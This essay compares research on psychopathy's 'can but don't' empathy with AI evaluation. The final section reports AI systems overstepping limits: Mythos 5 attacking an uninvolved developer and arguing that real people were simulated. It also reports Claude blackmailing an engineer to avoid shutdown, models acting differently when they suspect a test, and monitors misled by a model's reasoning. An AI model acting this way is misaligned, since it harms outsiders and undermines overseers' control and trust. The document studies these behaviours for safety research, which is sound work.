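A group average can also describe nobody in the group. If a study includes 10 men like Karl and 10 like Tom, the group averages 0.18 when just watching and 0.55 when instructed to empathise. The researchers might conclude that instructions partly restore empathy in psychopathy, when the instruction restored it fully in half of the men and did almost nothing for the rest. To detect this difference, researchers have to look at individual responses, with enough trials to measure each person reliably.

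Young people show signs of such differences. In the blue-dot experiment, focusing on fearful eyes strengthened the left amygdala response in the less callous boys with conduct problems. These boys also took longer to answer when shown fearful eyes than calm ones (728 versus 697 milliseconds), as if the fear had distracted them. The callous boys showed neither effect. Practice at looking at people's eyes might therefore help some boys with conduct problems and upset others.

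Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues found a different division. Pupils with diagnosed impulsivity or conduct problems moved their gaze to fearful eyes less often, which suggests a problem with attention. Pupils with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear, but did not move their gaze to the eyes significantly less often than others. However, one adult study in the review of eye movements found nearly the reverse. Antisocial traits were associated with looking at fearful eyes more, and interpersonal traits with looking at them less. Researchers therefore can't yet say which people have the attention problem.

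*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* separates psychopathic people from those who are impulsive and aggressive but not especially callous or charming. It concludes that the psychopathic group show the "can but don't" pattern in perspective-taking. The impulsive group can also take others' perspectives when asked, but may have subtle difficulty working out what people feel.

Even within the psychopathic group, success may depend on the task. In one experiment described in the review, callous adolescents were worse at judging the feelings of characters in a 15-minute film of a dinner party, although psychopathic people often do well with simple cartoons. The Dutch patients watched a film of two hands, so an instruction that worked for them might not work at a real dinner party.

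Researchers could easily explain every conflicting result by saying that each study happened to recruit a different subtype. To avoid this, they would have to sort people before the experiment, for example by their Factor 1 and Factor 2 scores, predict which group will respond to an eye cue and which to a reward, and check the predictions in new participants.

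## In what sense can they, and does it matter for blame and treatment?

Even if researchers learned which explanation fits which person, they would still have to decide in what sense a man can empathise if he responds to other people's pain only when someone asks him to. "Can" has several meanings, so "he can empathise" may be true of him in one sense and false in another. A court may need to know whether he could have acted differently on a particular evening, while a therapist needs to know what he still has to learn.

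### Being unable to try

The simplest account of ability is the conditional analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In the Dutch scanning study, the patients' brain activity was near normal when researchers asked them to try to empathise. If that activity was a sign of empathy, the patients could empathise by this standard.

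The standard objection is that a person may be unable to try. In an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would. But he can't bring himself to make that choice, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one.

Suppose a man is talking his elderly neighbour out of her savings when her voice starts to shake. On the attention reading, he would respond to her fear if he tried, but he has to notice it before he can try. It never occurs to him that there is anything to respond to. He has no aversion to responding, unlike Lehrer's man, who is repelled by the sweets.

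On the motivation reading, he notices her fear, could try to feel something about it, and doesn't. This is the clearest case of "can but don't", though not everyone whose problem is motivation fits it. A man who learned in a violent home to shut out other people's distress may now find letting it affect him as hard as Lehrer's man finds picking up a sweet.

On the affective-deficit reading, a man with psychopathy can try to empathise, but trying gives him only part of the response. He works out that another person is frightened, and perhaps remembers being frightened himself, but the other person's fear doesn't move him much. Whether he "can empathise" then depends on how much of the response empathy is taken to require.

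A further difficulty is that feeling sorry for someone may not be something people do by trying. The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for powers to act, and notes that speaking a sentence is an action but understanding one typically isn't. Feeling sorry seems closer to understanding. A person can decide to look at a face or imagine being in someone's position, but can't simply decide to feel sorry as a result.

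The neighbour's visitor may be unable to start caring about her by deciding to, but this need not excuse him. Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, notes that philosophers have usually taken the control needed for responsibility to be voluntary, but that many now think people can also be responsible for attitudes they control, if at all, through their value judgements. If the visitor doesn't care because he has judged that she doesn't matter, people will commonly still blame him.

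### Abilities that need the right conditions

Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she is in no position to serve now. On the attention reading, a psychopathic man seems to have the general ability to empathise but to lack the specific one whenever he is absorbed in something else. The comparison is imperfect because his own way of attending stops him, rather than something external like a missing racquet.

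Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) adds a distinction that fits the scanning results better. He imagines people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, whereas Margot can use any music. Both have a general ability even when no music is playing, but Margot's works in far more conditions.

Someone who empathises only when a researcher tells him to has, like Marvin, a real but narrow ability. Most people can empathise in more conditions than he can, though not in all of them. Whether he can empathise is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many conditions he can do it in. The scanning studies sampled very few conditions, all of them in a quiet laboratory where the participant had nothing to gain by ignoring anyone.

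| | Attention | Motivation | Affective deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he empathise if he tried? | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Could he have tried at the time? | Not unless something drew his attention to her | Usually, unless avoidance had become too strong | Yes |
| Does he have the general ability? | Yes | Yes | Part of it |
| Did he have the specific ability? | Probably not | Usually | Part of it |

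### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Much of the debate about blame uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them.

Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. As *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains, a receptive person recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand. For example, he sees that if one reason is enough to stop him, a stronger one must be enough too. To count as reactive, he only needs to be someone who would act on a good reason in at least one possible situation. If the theory required more, a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway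 would escape blame. Fischer and Ravizza defend the low requirement because they claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", so someone who can act on one reason can act on any.

On the motivation reading, the neighbour's visitor is in the same position as the shoplifter. He recognises her fear as a reason to stop, and he would stop if a police officer walked in, so he is responsible. On the attention reading, he doesn't recognise the reason at the time, but he would if somebody pointed it out. His responsibility is hardest to judge on the affective-deficit reading, because he knows that she is afraid and that other people would count this as a reason to stop, but he may give her fear about as much weight as a breach of table manners.

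The claim that reactivity is a single capacity matters a great deal here, and it may be wrong. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy suggests at least two systems for recognising reasons and at least two for reacting to them. If one system reacts to self-interest and another to other people's welfare, the fact that a man would stop for a police officer doesn't show that he could have stopped for his neighbour.

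Fischer and Ravizza propose to judge receptivity by having an interviewer ask the person about real and hypothetical situations and look for an understandable pattern in the answers. But an interview is a prompt, much like an instruction to empathise. A man might give the right answers about frightened neighbours when asked, yet never ask himself the same questions while sitting in a frightened neighbour's kitchen.

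*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* raises a related objection using research on autism, a very different condition. Autistic participants reasoned well about imaginary situations described to them but had more trouble when they had to come up with the situation themselves. In one study, 44% of those who passed a task of the first kind also passed a standard test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, compared with 76% of a comparison group. When other researchers stated the false belief explicitly, autistic participants did better. The paper argues that someone with this difficulty could meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some actions. A psychopathic man who recognises distress only when prompted might be another example.

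### Philosophers who disagree about psychopathy

Shoemaker separates two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses his character, and he is accountable for it if it is appropriate for others to be angry with him. According to Heidi Maibom's summary in *Psychopathy*, a 2018 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, Shoemaker thinks it is fitting to feel disdain for a psychopath's character, but that the psychopath's deficient empathy makes him the wrong target for anger.

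Neil Levy and Jeanette Kennett reach a similar conclusion by arguing that weak emotions may leave psychopaths unable to tell moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, from conventions, such as parking rules. Someone who can't see the difference doesn't understand what morality demands, so he isn't fully responsible. Kennett has also argued that the problem lies in practical reason, because psychopaths don't really grasp what it is to have an end or what reasons an end provides.

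Maibom disagrees with this whole approach. She argues that psychopaths lack very few capacities altogether, and suggests that they may be able to empathise perfectly well but often choose not to. She compares them to people who love their dogs and eat factory-farmed meat. Such people can empathise, but have a blind spot where empathy would be inconvenient. If psychopaths are like this, saying that they lack empathy isn't enough to excuse them. A defender would have to show that the impairment is severe enough to stop them knowing right from wrong, or that it reduces responsibility in some other way.

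The comparison with meat-eaters assumes that the motivation reading is correct, at least for many psychopathic people. It would also be more convincing if psychopathic people clearly empathised with somebody, the way meat-eaters with dogs empathise with their pets. But in Groat's study, people with more psychopathic traits were worse at judging the feelings of those closest to them.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong uses an experiment to defend the opposite conclusion. Many legal systems excuse defendants whose mental disorder leaves them unable to appreciate that what they did was wrong, which these systems treat as more than knowing it was wrong. To test for appreciation, he and his collaborators measured prisoners' automatic reactions to words such as "murder". The words triggered negative reactions in prisoners with low psychopathy scores, but these reactions were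 much weaker or absent in prisoners with high scores, who still reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, so courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them securely for treatment.

Participants in the experiment can't easily fake reactions that take less than a second. But these reactions are automatic and therefore spontaneous, so they are more evidence for the "don't" half of the pattern. The prisoners might still appreciate that murder is wrong when they stop and think about it. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument works only if appreciation has to be automatic, and the law doesn't obviously require that.

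In the same special issue, Anneli Jefferson and Katrina Sifferd argue that the diagnosis settles very little, because people who receive it differ so much. They want courts to ask directly whether a defendant could understand the rules and control his behaviour. Most American states use the M'Naghten rule, which covers only understanding. The alternative in the Model Penal Code also excuses people who lack a substantial capacity to obey the law. Jefferson and Sifferd prefer the second test, but think many psychopaths would not be excused under either.

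Because the evidence is mixed, the outcome of a case may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Shaw, in *Legal Responsibility*, gives reasons to think that a reasonable doubt about psychopaths' capacity for moral understanding should be enough to exempt them from punishment. Under that standard, disagreement among experts could excuse a defendant, but it would count against him if he had to prove his incapacity.

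### Are psychopaths morally impaired at all?

Levy's and Kennett's argument depends on the finding that psychopaths struggle to distinguish moral rules from conventions, which has not held up well. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, traces it to a 1995 experiment in which Blair compared 10 psychopaths with 10 other people. Blair could not fully replicate the result in two further studies, and later researchers found that psychopaths could make the distinction. By May 2019, the original study had 1,723 citations, while the two follow-ups had only 346 and 163.

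Results for moral judgement in general are similar. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies (4,376 participants) that could not rule out that psychopathic people make the same moral judgements as everyone else. Any differences were small and not robust.

Larsen does suggest, however, that psychopaths' emotions are weaker than other people's, much as a short-sighted person sees less well without being blind. If so, they would agree that bullying is wrong, because they have some negative feeling about it, but it would seem less wrong to them than to others. Most experiments would miss this difference because they have asked whether an action is right or wrong. Larsen proposes asking which wrongs are bad enough to be illegal, since someone with weaker feelings might choose fewer.

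This is a milder version of the affective-deficit reading, and it is compatible with the scanning results. Its obvious weakness is that it turns findings that seemed to refute the emotional theory into findings that the theory predicts, so it needs new evidence. Larsen acknowledges that differences of degree would be hard to measure, and that his account would apply only to psychopaths whose emotions are weak across the board. If he is right about them, they are probably less to blame, though not blameless. A man who feels that robbing his neighbour is only slightly wrong has less to hold him back, but he still knows that he shouldn't do it.

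### From the scanner to the crime

Psychopathic patients' brains responded almost normally when researchers told them to empathise, but a prosecutor who cited this result wouldn't by itself show that a man who committed a crime for money could have cared about his victim. Most importantly, the instruction made the difference in the experiment, and nobody told this man to empathise. The patients were also watching a film of two hands, while he was in the middle of a crime. A stronger brain response isn't the same as caring, and the scans describe a group whose average may not fit him.

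Jefferson and Sifferd think at least some psychopaths may be able to compensate for weak emotions by directing their attention, but they are also cautious about this step. They note that the experiments don't directly test the capacities that matter for responsibility. If weak emotions only make it harder to act well in certain situations, being able to compensate in those situations is highly relevant. But if weak emotions have stunted a person's moral understanding since childhood, compensating briefly as an adult may achieve much less.

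Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, came closer to testing moral decisions by giving 60 male offenders in Germany dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. After some dilemmas, the men saw emotional faces but only had to guess the victim's sex. After others, they had to say what emotion they had probably caused. The interpersonal, emotional, lifestyle and antisocial parts of the PCL-R predicted different effects in these two conditions, so thinking about a victim's feelings doesn't seem to influence all psychopathic offenders in the same way. The faces appeared after each decision, so they could affect only later ones.

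A defence lawyer could also claim too much. Even if the man could not have cared about his neighbour, he could perhaps have left her savings alone. The law requires restraint, and people often restrain themselves without empathy, because they know something is wrong or don't want to go to prison. Evidence about empathy therefore bears more on whether anger at him is appropriate, in Shoemaker's sense, than on whether he is guilty.

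He may also be to blame for something he did earlier. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting didn't see the cyclist, but she chose to text. Similarly, a man who knows he stops noticing people when he wants something could take precautions, such as agreeing to discuss money with his neighbour only when someone else is present. This assumes he knows this about himself, though, and Maibom observes that psychopaths generally have quite poor self-knowledge.

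### What each explanation recommends

If the problem is attention, treatment should teach people to notice others without being told. In Kittle's terms, the aim is to make Marvin more like Margot, so that his ability works in more conditions. A therapist might start with explicit instructions, move on to subtler cues, and then remove the cues. The trial of attention training in prisoners suggests that practice can improve performance on laboratory tasks, but it did not measure empathy.

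If the problem is motivation, teaching empathy as a skill is unlikely to work. Maibom cites research suggesting that rapists lack empathy mainly for their own kind of victim, and that child molesters can be quite empathetic towards women who have been raped. General empathy training would not address this selective lack of empathy, and earlier attempts to use it with psychopaths did not help. She suggests working on whatever stops a particular offender from empathising with the people he harms.

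A simpler method is to reward good behaviour. This can reduce harm without making anyone more empathic, though the effect may last only as long as the rewards do. Sinnott-Armstrong says that intensive behavioural programmes developed by Michael Caldwell show some promise in reducing harm, even if they don't cure psychopathy.

If the emotional response is impaired, therapists could try to strengthen it, for instance by helping patients recognise the weak feelings they have. When that fails, clear rules and reliable consequences may be more useful than appeals to the victim's suffering.

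The dictator-game experiment by Mayer and colleagues gives some idea of how much effect a prompt alone can have. It involved 42 violent offenders in a Munich prison and 33 men from outside the prison. The researchers first told the men to focus on the feelings of the people in 44 short videos, half of which showed suffering. When the men watched the videos again, they divided 10 units of money between themselves and the person in each video, and received real money for the units they kept. They also played one ordinary round with a hypothetical player they had not seen.

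| Recipient | Average gift from offenders | Average gift from comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical player | 4.12 | 5.27 |
| Person doing everyday things | 2.16 | 3.28 |
| Person suffering | 6.83 | 8.08 |

The offenders gave about three times as much money to suffering people as to people going about their day, and the increase was nearly as large as in the comparison group (4.67 units against 4.80). That is encouraging, but the suffering people also looked as if they needed the money more, so the men could have given more out of fairness, without feeling much.

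Across both groups, men with higher psychopathy scores gave less to suffering people (a correlation of −0.38). Among the offenders, higher scores also went with weaker reported feelings about the videos (about −0.35). Scores were less strongly related to how badly the offenders thought the person in the video felt (−0.19, not significant). This looks like understanding without being moved, although in a sample of 42 the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The psychopathy scores came from a questionnaire rather than the PCL-R, so willingness to admit to callousness could explain part of the link with weak feelings.

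Mayer and colleagues conclude that programmes to increase empathy should target particular subgroups instead of violent offenders in general. Their results don't show that prompting fails in the most psychopathic men, because the correlations concern how much the men gave, not how much the videos changed their giving. The researchers also didn't follow the men afterwards to see whether they treated anyone differently.

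## What do the three readings imply for testing AI systems?

People who test AI systems have the same problem as a therapist whose patient behaves well in every session. Testers can watch what a system does during a test, but they want to know what it will do later, when people give it long tasks and don't check each step. Most advanced systems are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers call a language model an agent when it is connected to software tools that let it run programs and send messages as well as answer questions.

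### What a model can do and what it would do

A capability test measures how well a model performs under favourable conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, runs many such tests. According to its *Incident Report*, it tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off to assess what they can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. The testers remove obstacles to see the model's best performance, much as the researchers in the scanning studies told participants to try.

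A propensity test measures what a model does when it could cause harm and nobody has asked it to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes methods for checking whether advanced AI systems reliably follow intended goals. The researchers gave four models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research, but confirmed no cases. However, two of the models often refused to engage with the safety research, so the result may partly reflect a lack of opportunities for sabotage.

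If a model passes a test of whether it can do harm, we still know little about whether it would try, and vice versa. For example, a model might try to break into a computer without having the skill, and its successor might succeed. Another model might have the skill but never try, and a criminal could look for a way to make it cooperate.

In July 2026, a capability test accidentally revealed something about propensity. UK AISI had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*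 (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI had designed the exercise to measure skill, so it had no separate measure of what the model would do to a stranger who was useful to it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested this propensity directly. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to attack an outsider instead. They also read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, to see why they stopped when they did.

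| Model | Runs with a full attack attempt on an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't go through with one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
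| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

(The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.)

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's seems to be largely because the attack was too difficult for it. Its low rate partly reflects limited capability and might rise if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process before the exercise was over. The reasons in the last column are only a rough guide, since many runs contained a mixture of reasons and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

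### Measuring propensity under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to remove capability from the measurement. They gave each model simulated tools that would do the dangerous part for it, so even a model that knew nothing about chemical weapons, for example, could choose to misuse such knowledge. They define propensity as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to.

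Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools, one safe and one harmful, either of which is supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the consequences of using it. The researchers make the safe tool always return an error, so the agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. These may concern, for example, a deadline, lost revenue, or plans to replace the agent. The 5,874 tasks combine 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and attempts by an AI to copy itself or gain resources. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at least once.

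With no pressure, OpenAI's o3 scored about 2.2%, one of the lowest results, while the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 57.8%. When the researchers raised the pressure to the highest level, the average across all models was 46.9%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be safer or more dangerous. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may score very differently.

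The 46.9% figure is easy to misread because a task counts as failed if the model fails at any of 13 levels, including the one without pressure. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing at each level would fail about 49% of tasks. The actual failures were less evenly spread, and many came as soon as the pressure began. But an agent in ordinary use rarely has a safe tool that never works and a series of executives demanding results.

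The zero-pressure score is closer to what Keysers and Gazzola meant by propensity. The high-pressure score shows how many models will cause harm when conditions favour it, so it is more like a measure of ability. Both scores are useful because real work involves pressure, but a developer who quotes only one could make the same model look safe or alarming.

### Stating the harm and acting anyway

Some models can describe another person's situation correctly but don't use that knowledge when a task requires it. *SimpleToM* (2024), a dataset by Gu and colleagues, provided an early demonstration using short stories in which one character lacks some information. For example, a story might mention that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour and that a shopper is carrying it to the till. A researcher can test explicit understanding by asking a model whether the shopper knows the milk is sour.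 Asking whether she will pay for it or complain, or whether it was reasonable of her to pay, tests whether the model applies that understanding.

The leading models of the time did much better on the explicit questions than on the applied ones. They would correctly answer that a character didn't know something, then predict behaviour that made sense only if she did. Reminding a model of its earlier answer about what the character knew improved its predictions considerably. This looks a lot like "can but don't" in perspective-taking, although the models were only answering questions about fictional people and their answers could not affect anyone.

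The models in *PropensityBench* used forbidden tools under pressure, even though they called those tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average when Sehwag and colleagues asked about them.

The investigation of Mythos 5 contains the clearest recent example, because the researchers could compare answers and actions at the same point in the same task. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a written summary to keep the text within its limit. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the attack, removing wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was using the real internet.

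Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator supplied all the responses to the model's actions, so nobody was at risk. They ran the continued task 25 times for each of nine numbers of clarifications.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four of them, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. That result makes a true rate below about 86% unlikely, though 25 runs can't show that the model would always continue.

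The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They stress that the instruction did not always work, which is a fair concern, but it worked in the other 22. Mythos 5 could therefore usually hold back when its notes contained a ban, but did not when they contained only the facts that made the ban necessary.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person draws attention to the harm, much as an instruction to empathise draws attention to someone's feelings. The answer shows what the model can conclude when asked,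 but the model may not have been using that conclusion a moment earlier.

### Three hypotheses about the gap

Each of the three readings of psychopathy can suggest a hypothesis about models that say an action would cause harm and then take it anyway. These hypotheses, which don't require a model to have feelings, concern what information it uses, what its training rewarded, and whether anything in it makes harm to others count against an action.

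| Reading | Hypothesis about the model | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | It has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it while working on the task | A reminder at the moment of acting |
| Motivation | Training rewarded finishing tasks more than avoiding harm | Different incentives |
| Affective deficit | Nothing in the model gives harm to others much weight | Neither is enough, because the missing part has to be built |

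Some evidence fits the attention hypothesis. In the Mythos 5 investigation, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini used forbidden tools in 15.8% of tasks when the tools had alarming names, but in 59.3% when the same tools had harmless-sounding names. The warnings about consequences were identical, so the model had the information it needed either way. An alarming name may work like the instruction to look at the eyes, which helped callous boys recognise fear.

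The failure of the 16 clarifications seems to count against this hypothesis, but including information in a long summary is not quite the same as reminding the model of it. The model could overlook the information, as the callous boys overlooked the fear in a face in front of them. A stronger test would ask the model whether the attack would harm someone, keep its answer in the record, and then let it continue, as in the *SimpleToM* reminder. If it answered "yes" and attacked on the next turn, inattention would be a poor explanation.

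Inattention already looks like an incomplete explanation, because some models wrote about possible harm and attacked anyway. They often dismissed the concern by stating that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers models gave when asked whether the developer was real. One of the most common was that the developer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

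All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. As the task went on, it also answered more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers describe the pattern as "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about separate incidents, in which it found that Claude reasoned in a biased way about whether it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

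People reinterpret inconvenient suffering too, as Zaki's theory describes, but they presumably have something to avoid, such as guilt or losing money. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model may instead reason this way because training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. They had no access to training details and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

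Outside researchers could test part of the idea by changing the rules of the exercise so that any run affecting an outsider would score zero. Concluding that the developer was simulated would then be risky instead of convenient. If the model made fewer invalid arguments under this rule, that would support the motivation hypothesis. But the rule would also remind the model that outsiders matter, so researchers would need a comparison condition with an equally prominent reminder and no penalty. The pressure messages in *PropensityBench* changed incentives in the opposite direction and made models behave worse, but those incentives were only described in the text, and nobody actually rewarded or punished the models.

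A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for how much reward they receive for finishing tasks. Only the developers can do this with their most advanced models.

Training also makes the motivation and deficit hypotheses harder to tell apart in models than in people. If a reward gets a psychopathic man to behave better for an afternoon, it has probably not given him a new emotional response. Rewards in training permanently change the model, so they might add whatever was missing. The best clue is how far an improvement spreads. It should extend to situations unlike the training examples if training strengthens a general concern about harm, but stay close to those examples if training teaches only a set of approved actions.

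### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far such improvements spread, mostly in older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

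The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also behaved well but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI acted rightly in both sets of examples, so the discussion of ethics and values seems to have made the difference.

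In a third set of examples, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. This set worked as well as a set of test-like examples about 28 times larger. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written statement of how it should behave.

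The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like examples improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that improving scores this way is risky, because developers lose a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Therapists who drilled a patient in the answers to an empathy questionnaire would lose a warning sign in the same way.

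These results fit the idea that the older models lacked something that the right training could supply. Kutasov and colleagues reach a similar view in a different way. They considered whether the blackmail came from rewards in training or from gaps in it, and they think gaps are the more likely cause. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. The model had learned how to behave when talking to people, but not when acting on its own. In one experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of the training conversations. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

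Such a gap would also lead a model to answer questions correctly but act wrongly during a task, as in the Mythos 5 experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions about its situation. But this gap probably isn't the whole explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic had used the improved methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 until the paper appeared in May 2026. Mythos 5 came out the following month, so Anthropic presumably used them on it too.

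Kutasov and colleagues make a weaker case against rewards as the cause than they do for gaps. Part of their evidence is that alignment kept improving during further training with rewards, but those rewards were for harmless behaviour. The result doesn't show what happens when developers reward a model for solving difficult technical problems, which is closer to the worry about Mythos 5. The researchers also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

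### How far the comparison with psychopathy goes

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that work on artificial empathy concentrates on understanding emotions and appearing to respond to them, and neglects feeling. They thought this could produce sociopathic machines, with something like cognitive empathy but no affective empathy. They proposed making artificial agents vulnerable to harm themselves, so that another's suffering could have some meaning for them.

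That argument depends on the affective-deficit reading. If psychopathic people mostly fail to notice distress, or have little reason to engage with it, then a machine without feelings wouldn't necessarily resemble them, and giving it feelings might not make it kind. Decety and colleagues' scans of prisoners suggest that a man can feel his own pain intensely and be indifferent to a stranger's. The advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why* also improved the model's behaviour without any attempt to give it feelings.

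The word "deficit" can mislead here too. Someone with no broken part of the brain may rarely think about other people's feelings because doing so has never been rewarding and so never became a habit. An AI system could likewise ignore outsiders because its training never rewarded considering them. Developers would then do better to examine what they rewarded than to look for a missing component.

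The larger problem is that similar behaviour can have different causes. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude resorted to blackmail partly because it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In one test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. None of the three readings of psychopathy involves a cause like this.

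Models trained on identical examples of good behaviour can also adopt different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how an AI should behave before training them on examples, and found that the models' values could depend on which documents they were given. A test that resembled the shared examples might not reveal the difference.

Instructions also work differently for language models. How the Dutch patients responded before anyone asked them to empathise gave some idea of what they did by default. A language model has no comparable default, because every run starts from text that somebody supplied, and that text directly shapes what the model does. The same model can behave better after a line about honesty and worse after a line telling it to stop at nothing. When an instruction makes a model behave well, this shows that the model can produce the behaviour,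 but it is weak evidence that the instruction uncovered a stable disposition. For an AI system, "spontaneous" behaviour can only mean what it does under instructions that don't mention the harm, and testers need to try many versions of those instructions.

In other respects, AI systems are much easier to study than people. Repeated viewing may have affected the Dutch patients, but Järviniemi and colleagues could return Mythos 5 to the same point in its task, change a few sentences, and run it again unaffected by the earlier run. They could also ask it a question in one run without affecting its behaviour in another.

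This advantage is shrinking because models increasingly recognise tests. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of the simulated exercises, but it identified this purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test far more often, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked. They may have better dispositions, or they may behave well only when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. UK AISI gives the same warning about its tests for research sabotage.

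A bad result can also be harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is in a simulation. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated, which was true. Its attacks on outsiders might therefore overstate what it would do to real ones. But Mythos 5 had attacked a real developer while describing people like him as "personas", so it is not a good idea to dismiss a model's behaviour because it stated that nobody real was involved.

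Prisoners have a similar incentive to show concern when their release may depend on it, and the usual response is to find out how they behave elsewhere. Developers can do this by monitoring AI systems in everyday use, where there are fewer signs of a test. But a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can also be misled by an argument that the target is simulated. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason. Monitors therefore need to check whom an action affects without relying on the model's description.
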